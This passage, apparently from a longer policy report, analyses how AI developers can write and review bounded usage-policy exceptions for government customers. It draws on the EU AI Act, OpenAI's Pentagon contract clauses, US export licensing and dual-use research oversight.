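Even for these purposes, the member state must first pass a law that permits the use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In a real emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They must be looking for a specific person, except where there is a terrorist threat. Two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

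A developer could copy this structure by publishing a closed list of purposes and reviewing each request within it. Agencies would know which purposes could be considered, and reviewers would not have to argue about requests outside the list. The Act's version has one weakness to avoid, which is that it treats identification from recorded footage separately. As Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) points out, the ban therefore does not stop police from searching yesterday's video for the same face. Anthropic's tracking rule avoids this gap because it also covers old records.

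The other weakness is that the third purpose depends partly on national sentencing law. A country can make a listed offence eligible for live facial recognition by raising the maximum sentence from three years to four. The Act limits this by listing the offences that can qualify. An exception that refers to the customer's law needs a similar limit that the customer cannot change.

### Arguments over a never-excepted tier

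The main argument for making some prohibitions absolute is that reviewers work under pressure. The agency with the most alarming request often gives the most urgent reasons for it, and the developer's sales staff want the contract. If no employee can grant an exception for biological weapons, nobody can talk an employee into granting one. Outsiders can also check an absolute rule more easily, because a single leaked exception would prove that the developer had broken it, whereas a single leaked approval reveals little about whether case-by-case review works. For some harms, monitoring comes too late, since cutting off an account does not recover a pathogen design that the model has already supplied.

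However, nobody can foresee every good use that a prohibition will block. Anthropic's weapons rule bars modifying a biological agent so that it resists medical countermeasures, but a government vaccine laboratory may have good reason to study which mutations would make its vaccine ineffective.

Absolute bans are also hard to maintain politically. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but by December it had accepted the police exceptions in a provisional deal, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Anthropic kept two absolute prohibitions and lost its largest military customer.

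On balance, a developer should keep the tier of prohibitions that allow no exceptions, but make it very short and describe each item by what the user does. For example, "scoring residents on their political loyalty" is a better entry than "mass surveillance", because two parties can both renounce mass surveillance while disagreeing about what it is. If the developer changes its mind about an item, it should rewrite the rule publicly for everyone rather than reserve the discretion to make exceptions, as the State Department does with its own list.

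Developers should also be wary of putting a temporary objection in this tier. Amodei's point about Claude's unreliability in autonomous weapons is a good reason for a strong presumption of refusal, which the company would revisit as test results improve, but not for a permanent refusal.

### Nine fields to fill in

A bounded exception at any tier needs nine fields filled in. If the drafter leaves one blank, the customer will fill it in later, probably in good faith and in its own favour.

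- End user: the office whose staff may use the model, and preferably their roles. "The Ministry of Defence" may include an intelligence service.
- End use: the task and what comes out of it. A list of leads for an analyst is a different product from a list of people to detain.
- Legal authority: the statute, warrant or order that the customer relies on, with its date. This should be a further requirement on top of the end use, never the definition of it.
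- People affected: whom the customer may examine, whom it may not, and what it must do about people who turn up in the data by chance.
- Data: the sources that the customer may feed in, and whether they include records bought from brokers.
- Model version: the version that the developer has assessed. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions were limited in this way.
- Deployment: where the model runs and which other systems it can act on.
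- Duration: the date on which the permission lapses if nobody does anything.
- Onward transfer: who may receive the results, and whether contractors or allied services may share the access.

Legal authority causes the most trouble because a drafter can easily use it in place of limits on end use, data and people affected. An exception for "lawful intelligence analysis" leaves all three to the customer's lawyers, even though it sounds like it limits them.

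### Reading OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a good text to test against these fields because OpenAI published several clauses on 28 February 2026 and two more on 2 March. The company announced three red lines: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. As announced, these belong in the never-excepted tier, but the contract's wording is more conditional. The first five rows of the table come from the original text and the last three from the March additions.

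| Wording | What it excludes | What it lets through | If the law or directive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | Illegal uses | Every legal use that no other clause limits | The permission changes with the law |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Handing the model a weapon that a rule reserves for human control | Handing it any other weapon | The Pentagon can shrink the limit by rewriting its own policy |
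| No high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Replacing an official whose approval a rule requires | Automating a decision that no rule reserves for a person | The limit disappears along with the approval rule |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring without any limits | Monitoring under some limit, and arguably the use of bought data | The clause refers to several authorities, and a president can rewrite one of them, Executive Order 12333 |
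| No domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Police work that the law closes to soldiers | Police work that the law opens to them, for instance under the Insurrection Act | Congress can widen the permission |
| Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans | Surveillance of Americans as the aim | Information on Americans that turns up in pursuit of another aim | Unclear, because the ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws" |
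| No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with bought data | Following an American on purpose through purchased records | Arguably, searches of data that the government already holds | The ban depends on what the Department "understands" |
| Intelligence agencies need a new agreement | Direct use by the National Security Agency (NSA) and similar bodies | Possibly, work that another office does for them | No legal change is needed, only a new deal |

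The most important Department policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The contract's limit applies only where a rule requires human *control*. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander who exercises judgment when launching a weapon has satisfied the directive, and that the directive therefore never requires control in the contract's sense. The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it cannot trigger the contract's limit if the model runs a cyberattack by itself.

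The Pentagon decides what "appropriate" means as well. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, notes that the US government calls it a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so a new memo could change what the contract allows for those weapons.

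The surveillance clause of 28 February had a large gap because it covered only "private information", which did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Axios. OpenAI may not have noticed the gap. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, was asked whether the Pentagon could collect or analyse commercial data at scale, and she replied that it had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified 2022 report that described the government, including the Pentagon, doing exactly what Mulligan had been asked about. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. A developer that defines a permission by the customer's law has to know that law in detail, including interpretations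 that the customer keeps secret.

The March additions are an improvement. The sentence on bought data, read literally, prohibits more than the law does, since the government maintains that it may buy and analyse such data. The Pentagon accepted that sentence three days after it had cut off Anthropic in a dispute partly about surveillance. Specific limits can evidently be negotiated, even with a customer that has ordered any-lawful-use clauses for all its contracts.

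Most of the criticism of the additions concerns the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The digital-rights group EFF calls such terms "weasel words". US agencies have long described their collection of Americans' data as incidental to targeting foreigners. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military had location data on nearly a million Americans and could still say that it had not tracked any of them intentionally.

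Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that an intent test makes compliance depend on how the customer describes the task, when it should depend on what the system produces. Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or requiring a set procedure whenever such results appear. The broader definition is better for the people affected, but an agency will find the procedure easier to accept because it can continue its work and handle information about Americans under a fixed rule.

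The clause's verbs are also a problem. Laperruque notes that the government has long treated surveillance as the act of collecting data, which excludes searching a database it already holds. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The term "U.S. persons" is limited too. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), one of the statutes the clause cites, it covers citizens and permanent residents but not, say, a foreign student in Ohio.

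The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", could reinforce the ban or restrict it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the agreement defines its limits by citing authorities that the Pentagon interprets. A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by putting the duty to obey the law in a separate sentence.

OpenAI published no contract language for the exclusion of intelligence agencies. It said serving them would take a new agreement, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds like a smaller step. Carson did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Laperruque asks whether, even if it is, an intelligence officer on a joint task force could use the system, or could ask a colleague in another part of the department to run a query. Of the nine fields, OpenAI has said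 only who the end user is not, and has published nothing on onward transfer.

These readings are all based on extracts, and other parts of a contract can weaken or strengthen a clause. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment of 27 February that was released after a lawsuit. The government had blacked out its entire section on system oversight. OpenAI told the outlet that its signed agreement reflects the red lines. In July, Warren (2026), a US senator, was still asking Hegseth to provide the full terms and to say whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

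An exception should state that its limits prevail over the technical specification, because a definition in a list of deliverables can matter as much as a prohibition. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one document in the same release defined "OpenAI Mission Models" partly by their "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and it rejected the phrase. If the phrase had stayed, the Pentagon could have treated a model that refused to cross a red line as a faulty product.

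### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if the laws or policies change. Mulligan said that OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Gallego (2026), another US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rapid revision would curtail human judgment. President Trump set a deadline of early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A looser directive would leave the contract's limits on weapons as they were in February if OpenAI is right, but would loosen them if its critics are right.

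*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) is the fullest reply to OpenAI. It argues that "lawful" in a contract means lawful at the time a party acts, citing more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. In 1871, a railway gave a couple free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railway's promise was no longer enforceable. In a 1996 case, savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable statutes, and the Court read this to include statutes that Congress passed later.

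These cases don't settle OpenAI's problem. The railway case shows that a new law can forbid what a contract promised, but OpenAI needs protection from a new law or directive that permits what the contract ruled out. A customer can always promise to do less than the law allows. If the Pentagon agreed to use one company's model only under the standards of January 2023, Congress could still pass any law about autonomous weapons.

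Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the text is stronger. Parties who want a contract to follow the law as it stood at signing can include a "freezing clause", as some international investment agreements do, and the language OpenAI published contains none. They also doubt that such a clause would bind the US government, which is generally not liable when its public acts affect its own contracts. That doubt is reasonable when the clause claims to exempt a company from new laws, but less so when it is a plain promise not to use a product in a certain way.

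OpenAI's best evidence for the freeze is that the contract cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, since a drafter might well add a date to fix the version. But the date appears only in the sentence about verification and testing, not in the opening permission or the human-control condition. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of the directive that creates no duty of its own. Tillipman is more cautious and says outsiders cannot assess the freeze without the whole agreement. On the published words alone, the critics have the better argument.

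A developer that wants this protection should write the limit itself into the contract. For example, "A person must approve each use of force" keeps its meaning even if a directive changes. If the parties prefer to rely on the directive, they can attach a copy and agree that the attached text governs. They should also agree that a stricter law will apply at once, but a looser one will change nothing until both sides sign an amendment.

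### A vague exception rewritten

Suppose a national police force sends a developer this draft: "The National Police may use the model for lawful work against human trafficking. They will not intentionally use it to monitor innocent citizens." The draft fills in four fields vaguely and leaves five blank. A bounded version might read as follows.

| Field | Rewritten term |
|---|---|
| End user | The 30 analysts of the anti-trafficking unit, and no other police staff or contractors |
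| End use | Linking suspects, vehicles and addresses in open trafficking cases, to produce leads that an analyst checks; no recommendations to arrest or charge |
| Legal authority | A court order for each case, under the surveillance statute as it stood on 1 December 2026; the analyst enters the order's number with each query |
| People affected | Suspects named in the order and people who exchanged calls or messages with them, whatever their nationality; analysts delete results about anyone else within 48 hours |
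| Data | Phone and vehicle records obtained under the order; no purchased data and no facial images |
| Model version | The version named in the contract; a successor only after the developer has agreed in writing |
| Deployment | A separate account on the developer's servers, with no connection to other police systems |
| Duration | Six months, after which access ends unless both sides renew it |
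| Onward transfer | Reports may go to the prosecutor in the same case; immigration authorities and foreign services need a new exception |

Suppose an analyst buys a month of location data from a broker and asks the model to trace everyone whose phone was near a suspect's flat. The first draft probably allows this, because buying the data may be lawful, the purpose is to fight trafficking, and the analyst does not intend to monitor innocent neighbours, even though the model will monitor them. The rewritten version prohibits the query under both its limits on data and its limits on the people affected, so nobody has to establish what the analyst intended.

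The stricter wording could also miss a victim who was held in the flat and never called or messaged the suspect, but who might have appeared in the broker's data. If the unit thinks such cases are common, it can ask for a wider data field, perhaps limited to phones that stayed at the address for several nights in a row.

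## Receiving and reviewing a request, on the model of export licensing

US export officials review about 30,000 applications a year and decide how much of each applicant's description to believe. They follow published rules, and outside auditors check their work. An AI developer can borrow much of their procedure, and the audits suggest which parts to change.

### A dual-use application, step by step

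An Ohio company that wants to sell a thermal camera to a mining firm in Kazakhstan starts by classifying the camera, which means finding the entry that describes it on the Commerce Control List. That entry, the destination, the end user and the end use together determine whether the sale needs a licence. A company that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 750* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers the processing of applications, commits BIS to answering within 14 days. In fiscal 2023 the answer took 201 days on average, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

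The application then names the item, the parties to the sale and the end use. The licence covers only that item, those parties and that end use, so the Ohio company can't send its camera to a border-guard unit that the application didn't name, even if nobody explicitly forbade it. If the exporter lied or hid a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers how reliable each party is and reviews any available intelligence. It also screens every name against an internal watch list, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report on firearms licensing. BIS can ask for an overseas check on the buyer before it decides, though it completed only 54 of these checks in fiscal 2025.

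The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and each can tell BIS in advance which kinds it doesn't need to see. If the agencies disagree about an application, it moves up through a series of committees.

| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 9 days | BIS decides the case itself, returns it or refers it to the other agencies |
| Agency review | 30 days | Each agency recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial |
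| Operating Committee | 14 days, then 5 to appeal | The chair decides after considering the agencies' views |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 days, then 5 to appeal | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | 11 days, then 5 to appeal | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair |
| President | None stated | The President decides |

These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, a check abroad or a foreign government's assurances. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 of them went on to the next level. A Senate-confirmed official must sign any appeal beyond the Operating Committee, and the head of the agency must sign later appeals, so a dispute continues only if senior officials care about it.

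The rules favor approval. An agency that recommends denial has to cite the basis for it in statute and regulation. If the agency doesn't send a reasoned recommendation within 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection.

BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it without action or deny it. It returns applications that lack crucial information, and exporters can resubmit them. Before denying an application, BIS sends a letter of intent explaining its reasons and any changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial.

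### What ITAR adds

DDTC runs a similar review for defence articles but asks for more promises. Part 123 of the ITAR (eCFR) requires an application to export significant military equipment permanently to include a non-transfer and use certificate, Form DSP-83, signed by the exporter, the foreign consignee and the foreign end user. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the foreign parties promise not to resell the equipment or move it out of the named country without the State Department's written approval. For manufacturing and technical-assistance agreements that involve classified articles, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally requires a representative of the foreign government to sign as well, or to give the same assurances in a diplomatic note.

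The exporter must also disclose political contributions, fees and commissions on sales of $500,000 or more to foreign armed forces. DDTC often approves a sale with provisos, its name for conditions. A proviso might let a company explain how well a radar performs but not how its software works. For the largest sales, the State Department must notify Congress before it issues the licence. Congress then has a few weeks to try to block the sale by resolution, which the President can veto.

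The certificate is a useful precedent for an AI developer because governments do sign promises about end use to get equipment they want. But a developer has less power than a government to punish a broken promise, so it should treat a signature as evidence of who is responsible, not as a guarantee that the promise will be kept.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The latest published breakdown of outcomes is for fiscal 2023, when BIS approved 85% of 37,943 applications, returned 13% and denied 2%, and took 38 days on average. DDTC's results look similar. It approved about 82% of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years, returned almost all the rest and denied three, according to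 Export Compliance Daily (2025).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why these figures don't prove that officials approve nearly everything. Applying is slow and expensive, so companies seldom request a licence they expect BIS to refuse, and applicants who sense a refusal coming can withdraw. The totals also mix harmless goods with sensitive ones. The approval rate depends, too, on which applications the analyst counts. For exports to China from 2018 to 2022, BIS approved more than nine in ten of the applications it decided, but only 73% when CSET also counted those that BIS had returned.

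A low approval rate does not prove careful review either. BIS says it granted 16 new licences for companies on its Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, against more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, and calls this an end to "rubber-stamping". But Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS had put applications on hold in February 2025. Some of the fall in approvals may therefore be due to applications that were left undecided.

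The 62-day average has the same weakness, since it covers only applications that BIS finished. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed exporters between January and March 2026, and 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and exporters with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Both figures could be accurate if BIS reviews routine applications quickly and takes months to review contentious ones.

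The best evidence in BIS's favour is an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce Department OIG, 2024), which found that licensing officers' reviews adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports to China. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that broke the rules. If the sample was random, the error rate could still be up to about 4%, or some 700 licences. The audit also tested only whether officers followed the rules, and a buyer can misuse goods that an officer approved correctly.

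A developer that reports only "we approved eight of nine requests" would leave the public uninformed. It should also record the enquiries its sales staff turned away, and the requests that customers withdrew or that are still waiting.

### Where the reviews failed

In June 2025 GAO published a second report, also titled *Export Controls* (2025), on how BIS works with the other reviewing agencies. GAO interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, read their procedures and compared them with federal standards for internal control. It did not test a sample of licences, so its examples show how a review can fail but not how often.

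The most basic problem was that reviewers couldn't see the whole file. BIS writes reports on the legitimacy of foreign buyers and keeps them on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials didn't always know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denial simply because the dispute process would force BIS to share what it had. A developer that keeps a customer's documents in its sales system and its test results in its safety team's system could easily have the same problem.

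BIS also changed conditions after the agencies had settled them. Defense officials named seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions agreed in the Operating Committee. BIS replied that it had in fact imposed conditions on two of them, and that the conditions for the other five repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the transaction. BIS may have been right about each one, but the Defense officials, who had recommended approval with the agreed conditions, found out about the changes only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications.

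Staffing may have made careful review harder. BIS processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the part of the bureau that handles licensing grew from 217 positions to 218 by 2024. BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations but said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond to them further, according to GAO's page tracking the report.

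For its firearms report, GAO reviewed documents, analysed licensing data and interviewed officials between June 2023 and February 2025. It found that the State Department split its reviews of licence applications between two bureaus. Only the first had specialists and a database of firearms distributors for them to use. The second usually deferred to the first, but some applications may have gone only to the second. Officials in another State bureau told GAO that they would have recommended denial in a couple of cases but didn't know the deadline. State sent Commerce its view without theirs, and Commerce approved the licences.

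State had also told Commerce in 2020 that it didn't need to see certain firearms applications for 47 countries. Officials in the bureaus with regional and human-rights expertise told GAO they hadn't known about these instructions, although State later showed that at least one bureau had approved the memo containing them for its region. An agreement between State and Commerce to share watch lists expired in November 2022, and neither department noticed for about two weeks. They kept sharing the lists informally but still hadn't signed a new agreement by January 2025.

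In these failures, the right expert didn't see the file or missed the deadline, and the system recorded the lack of a reply as consent. None of them required a corrupt official or a reckless decision. The clearest lesson for a developer is that silence should not count as consent. If the safety reviewer hasn't answered by the deadline, the request should go to that reviewer's manager and not move ahead without an opinion.

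### Vetting the customer

Export screening concentrates on the parties to one transaction. A developer that needs to examine a police or army unit more closely can learn from the Leahy laws. These two statutes bar the US State and Defense Departments from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if they have credible information that it committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or an extrajudicial killing. Vetting usually starts at the US embassy, where staff check the unit and its commander against their records, and continues in Washington. A unit can become eligible again if its government takes adequate steps to bring those responsible to justice.

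The laws apply to individual units rather than whole countries. This suits a developer, which can refuse a counter-terrorism brigade with a record of torture and still serve the same country's forensic laboratory. "Credible information" is also a sensible standard because it doesn't require a conviction, which may never come if the unit's government controls the courts.

The vetting has gaps that a developer would inherit if it merely asked whether a unit had passed:

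- The laws cover US assistance and do not generally reach equipment that a foreign government buys with its own money.
- A unit can pass because no one has been able to investigate it. This is most likely in places where journalists and lawyers can't work safely.
- Equipment can move to another unit after delivery, and so can a login.
- Officials may hesitate to find allegations against an ally credible.
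- Spying on journalists is not in itself a gross violation of human rights, so a unit that does it can still pass.

The firearms report also shows a mismatch between two State lists. Of the 47 countries in State's instructions, seven were on its human-rights bureau's 2023 list for Leahy and munitions vetting. In one instruction, State wrote that it did not wish to review lower-value sales to government users in Mexico, but the human-rights list included those users as needing review.

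A developer should therefore ask specifically what the unit has done with similar tools. Useful sources include court judgments, data-protection rulings, parliamentary inquiries and local journalism. If a police unit misused a phone-tracking system three years ago, the reviewer should find out whether anyone lost their job and whether the unit now logs its searches. A new unit with no record should start with fewer users and an earlier expiry date, because the absence of complaints about it is almost no evidence that it will use the tool properly.

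### What the dossier must contain

The nine fields of a bounded exception say what the customer may do. The dossier has to give the developer reasons to believe that the customer needs this use and will stay within the limits. The customer should supply:

- a description of the task, with sample prompts, the outputs it hopes to get and what its staff will do with them
- an explanation of why permitted uses of the model, or other tools, are not enough
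- the text of the law, warrant or order it relies on, and the name of the body that can change it
- the record of the unit that will use the model, including past complaints and audits
- any internal approvals or waivers for the project, with the tests behind them
- a signed promise about end use and onward transfer from a senior official, and from each outside body that will receive the results

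The developer adds its own tests of the named model version on the requested tasks and a list of the safeguards it would have to loosen. Following the ITAR, it should also record the contract's value, who earns a commission on it and any political contributions connected with the sale. A reviewer who knows that the deal is worth a tenth of the year's government revenue will understand why a colleague keeps pressing for approval.

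The developer should give extra weight to documents from outside the sales relationship. A 2024 firearms rule, since repealed, required exporters to attach the buyer's import permit wherever the buyer's country required one, so that officials could tell that the buyer's government knew about the shipment. For a police request, a letter from the court or the data-protection regulator would similarly show that an outside body knew about the request. The developer should also follow the EAR's rule on false statements and state in the contract that an exception obtained through a material falsehood was never valid.

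Some dossiers will be incomplete because of secrecy. An intelligence agency may be unable to name its target, and a developer may have only a few employees with clearances. If those employees see the mission while the safety specialists see only a vague summary, the developer will have the same kind of split file that GAO criticised. At least one cleared reviewer should come from the safety team, and the customer should agree in writing to an unclassified description specific enough to limit the exception. If the customer can't provide one, the developer should refuse the request, because no one could later tell whether a use fell within the exception.

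### How far to rely on the customer's own approvals

Government customers often already have internal approvals when they request an exception. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. For civilian agencies, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

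An AI company has good reasons to defer to these processes. The agency knows its own operations, and its officials answer to ministers and legislatures. A small team at the company is unlikely to improve on a weapons review that took specialists a year, and repeating the review would strengthen the Pentagon's complaint that suppliers want a veto.

But government reviewers and the developer have different questions to answer. In a senior review, officials check whether a weapon meets the department's requirements. The developer also needs to know whether this version of its model fails in ways the department never tested. An agency's lawyers decide whether a search is lawful, but a usage policy may deliberately forbid lawful searches. The officials who approve a project also work for the government that wants it.

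A waiver should make the developer more careful, because it means the agency considered a protection and decided to do without it. If an immigration agency waives human oversight because it has too few officers, a developer that counted on those officers to catch the model's mistakes has lost one of its reasons to approve. The developer should ask for the waiver and the risk assessment, then decide whether another condition can make up for the missing oversight.

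Both texts can also change after an approval. The President has already ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, and M-25-21 replaced a memorandum only a year old. The dossier should contain a dated copy of the rule the reviewers applied, and the customer should confirm that the rule is still in force on the day the exception begins. A review under an older version may still be sound, but the developer should find out what the newer version removed.

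On balance, a developer should require the customer's approvals and treat them as good evidence that a named official has accepted responsibility. It should rely on the supporting tests and assessments only after reading them. An approval adds little to the review if the customer withholds those documents.

### Consultation and deadlines

Before anyone decides on a request, its file must cover what the model can do, what the customer's law allows, how the customer has behaved, and what could happen to the people affected. The developer's own staff probably know what the model can do. The other topics may need outside help, such as a lawyer from the customer's country or a researcher who has studied its police. If the customer objects to involving outsiders, the developer can ask them about the customer's record without describing the request. Sales staff should supply facts but make no recommendation.

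Everyone consulted should see the same file and answer in writing. If a negotiator later softens a condition, they must send the new wording back to the reviewer who asked for that condition, even when the change looks purely editorial. This would have prevented the quarrel over the seven licences and added perhaps a day to each.

Thirty days is a reasonable limit for an ordinary request. Congress has said that export licences should generally take about that long. The developer could spend five days checking that the dossier is complete, fifteen on consultation and ten on settling disagreements. It should pause the thirty days only by written notice that names the missing document. A request still undecided after thirty days should go to whoever has the final say, with the reviewers' disagreement attached. It should not be approved automatically, because that would reward customers for submitting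 confusing dossiers, or refused automatically, because that would let the developer avoid hard cases by ignoring them. In the current US climate, an automatic refusal might also lose the developer the whole contract.

Delay also encourages applicants to go outside the official process. Several exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood. An agency head who can't get an answer from the developer's reviewers will call the developer's chief executive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require BIS to explain to the applicant any delay beyond 120 days and to report its results to Congress every quarter. A developer can adopt both practices voluntarily, with a much shorter limit. The UK already publishes quarterly figures on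 its export licences, as in the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* for early 2026.

Reviewers can meet deadlines only if they have enough time, and BIS's flat staffing shows how easily demand can exceed what reviewers can handle. Before approving a new exception, the developer should count the hours its reviewers spend on existing ones, including renewals and checks on use. If they have no time to spare, it should hire more reviewers or openly postpone the new request.

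### Urgent requests

Some requests can't wait thirty days. Suppose kidnappers have taken a child, and a police force holds phone records that a model could search in an hour. If the developer has no procedure for urgent requests, someone will improvise one by telephone and run into the problems that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon exposed.

A developer can do most of its review before an emergency happens. A police force that expects to handle kidnappings can apply in advance for an exception that takes effect when a named commander declares a case and enters the court order or emergency authorisation. The developer then reviews each kind of emergency only once.

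In an unforeseen emergency, the customer should be able to submit a short form stating the threat, the deadline, the end user, the end use, the legal authority and the people whose data the model will search. A senior official at the customer signs it. Two on-call reviewers, neither of them from sales, answer within four hours. They can approve only uses in the case-by-case tier, and they should refuse any request that requires loosening a safeguard in a way the developer has never tested.

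The permission should expire automatically after 72 hours. The developer can build the expiry into the account so that access ends even if everyone forgets about it. A customer that needs longer has to file the full dossier, and the developer may grant one further 72-hour period while reviewing it. Without that limit, an agency could keep a permanent programme running by declaring one emergency after another. Such short permissions could force detectives to do paperwork in the middle of a kidnapping, which can last for weeks. The single extension should cover most such cases if the reviewers give the dossier priority.

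After a request goes through the fast route, a reviewer who took no part in the decision should compare the request with what happened. An agency that calls every request urgent will build up a record of emergencies that turned out to be routine, and the developer can then remove that agency's access to the fast route while keeping it open to others.

### Written reasons

BIS's letter of intent to deny is a good model for a refusal. It gives the legal basis, the facts behind the decision as far as secrecy allows, and the name of an official the applicant can talk to. A developer can also tell the agency how to fix its request, for example by writing "we could approve this if you removed purchased location data". If the refusal gives no explanation, the agency may send the same request again through someone more senior.

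Part 750 requires no similar statement when BIS approves a licence. A developer should give reasons for approvals as well, because the next customer will cite those approvals. The reasons should name the facts the approval depended on. For the anti-trafficking unit, the developer might write that it agreed because a court authorises each search and an outside auditor has inspected the unit every year since 2023. An immigration agency that asks for "the same exception as the police" would then have to show that it has the same court authorisation and outside inspections.

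## Choosing who decides, with lessons from dual-use research committees

At an AI developer, the people who best understand a request for an exception usually gain from approving it. Universities have the same conflict of interest when they review dangerous biology research. The United States has spent 14 years trying to get universities to make sound decisions despite it, and auditors have recorded many of the ways this went wrong.

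### How a dual-use review works

Suppose a virologist wanted to find out which mutations would let a strain of bird flu spread between ferrets. Under the 2014 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the virologist checked the experiment against two lists, one of 15 agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If the experiment matched both, the virologist reported it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee that the university could form from its existing biosafety committee.

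The committee decided whether someone could readily misuse the results. If so, it weighed the risks against the benefits and worked out a mitigation plan with the virologist. The plan might include changing the experiment's design, tightening laboratory security or testing whether existing drugs still worked against the altered strain. The agency funding the research then had to approve the plan.

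In 2017 the federal government added a review, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), for experiments that could produce a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it. A funding agency, in practice the National Institutes of Health (NIH), referred a proposal to an HHS group. The group applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question, and sent back a recommendation that the agency was free to ignore.

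The committee at the university seeking the grant could block a project, while the federal group could only advise. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, according to NIH officials, NIH would not fund a project without approval from the institution's own committee.

### From the 2012 policy to the one now in force

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dual-use research of concern (DURC) in the work they funded, and the 2014 policy gave duties to universities as well. In autumn 2014 the government also stopped funding experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That pause lasted until the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework replaced it.

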